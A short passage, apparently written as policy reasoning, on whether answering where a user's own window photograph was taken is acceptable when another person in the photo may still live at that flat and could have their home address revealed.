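If a user truthfully says the photograph at the window is their own, they aren't compromising anyone else's privacy, so the policy appears to permit the question. The policy is less clear if another person is standing beside them. The user knows, or once knew, where they both were and is asking only to be reminded. But if the other person still lives in the flat, an exact answer also reveals that person's current home address without their consent.
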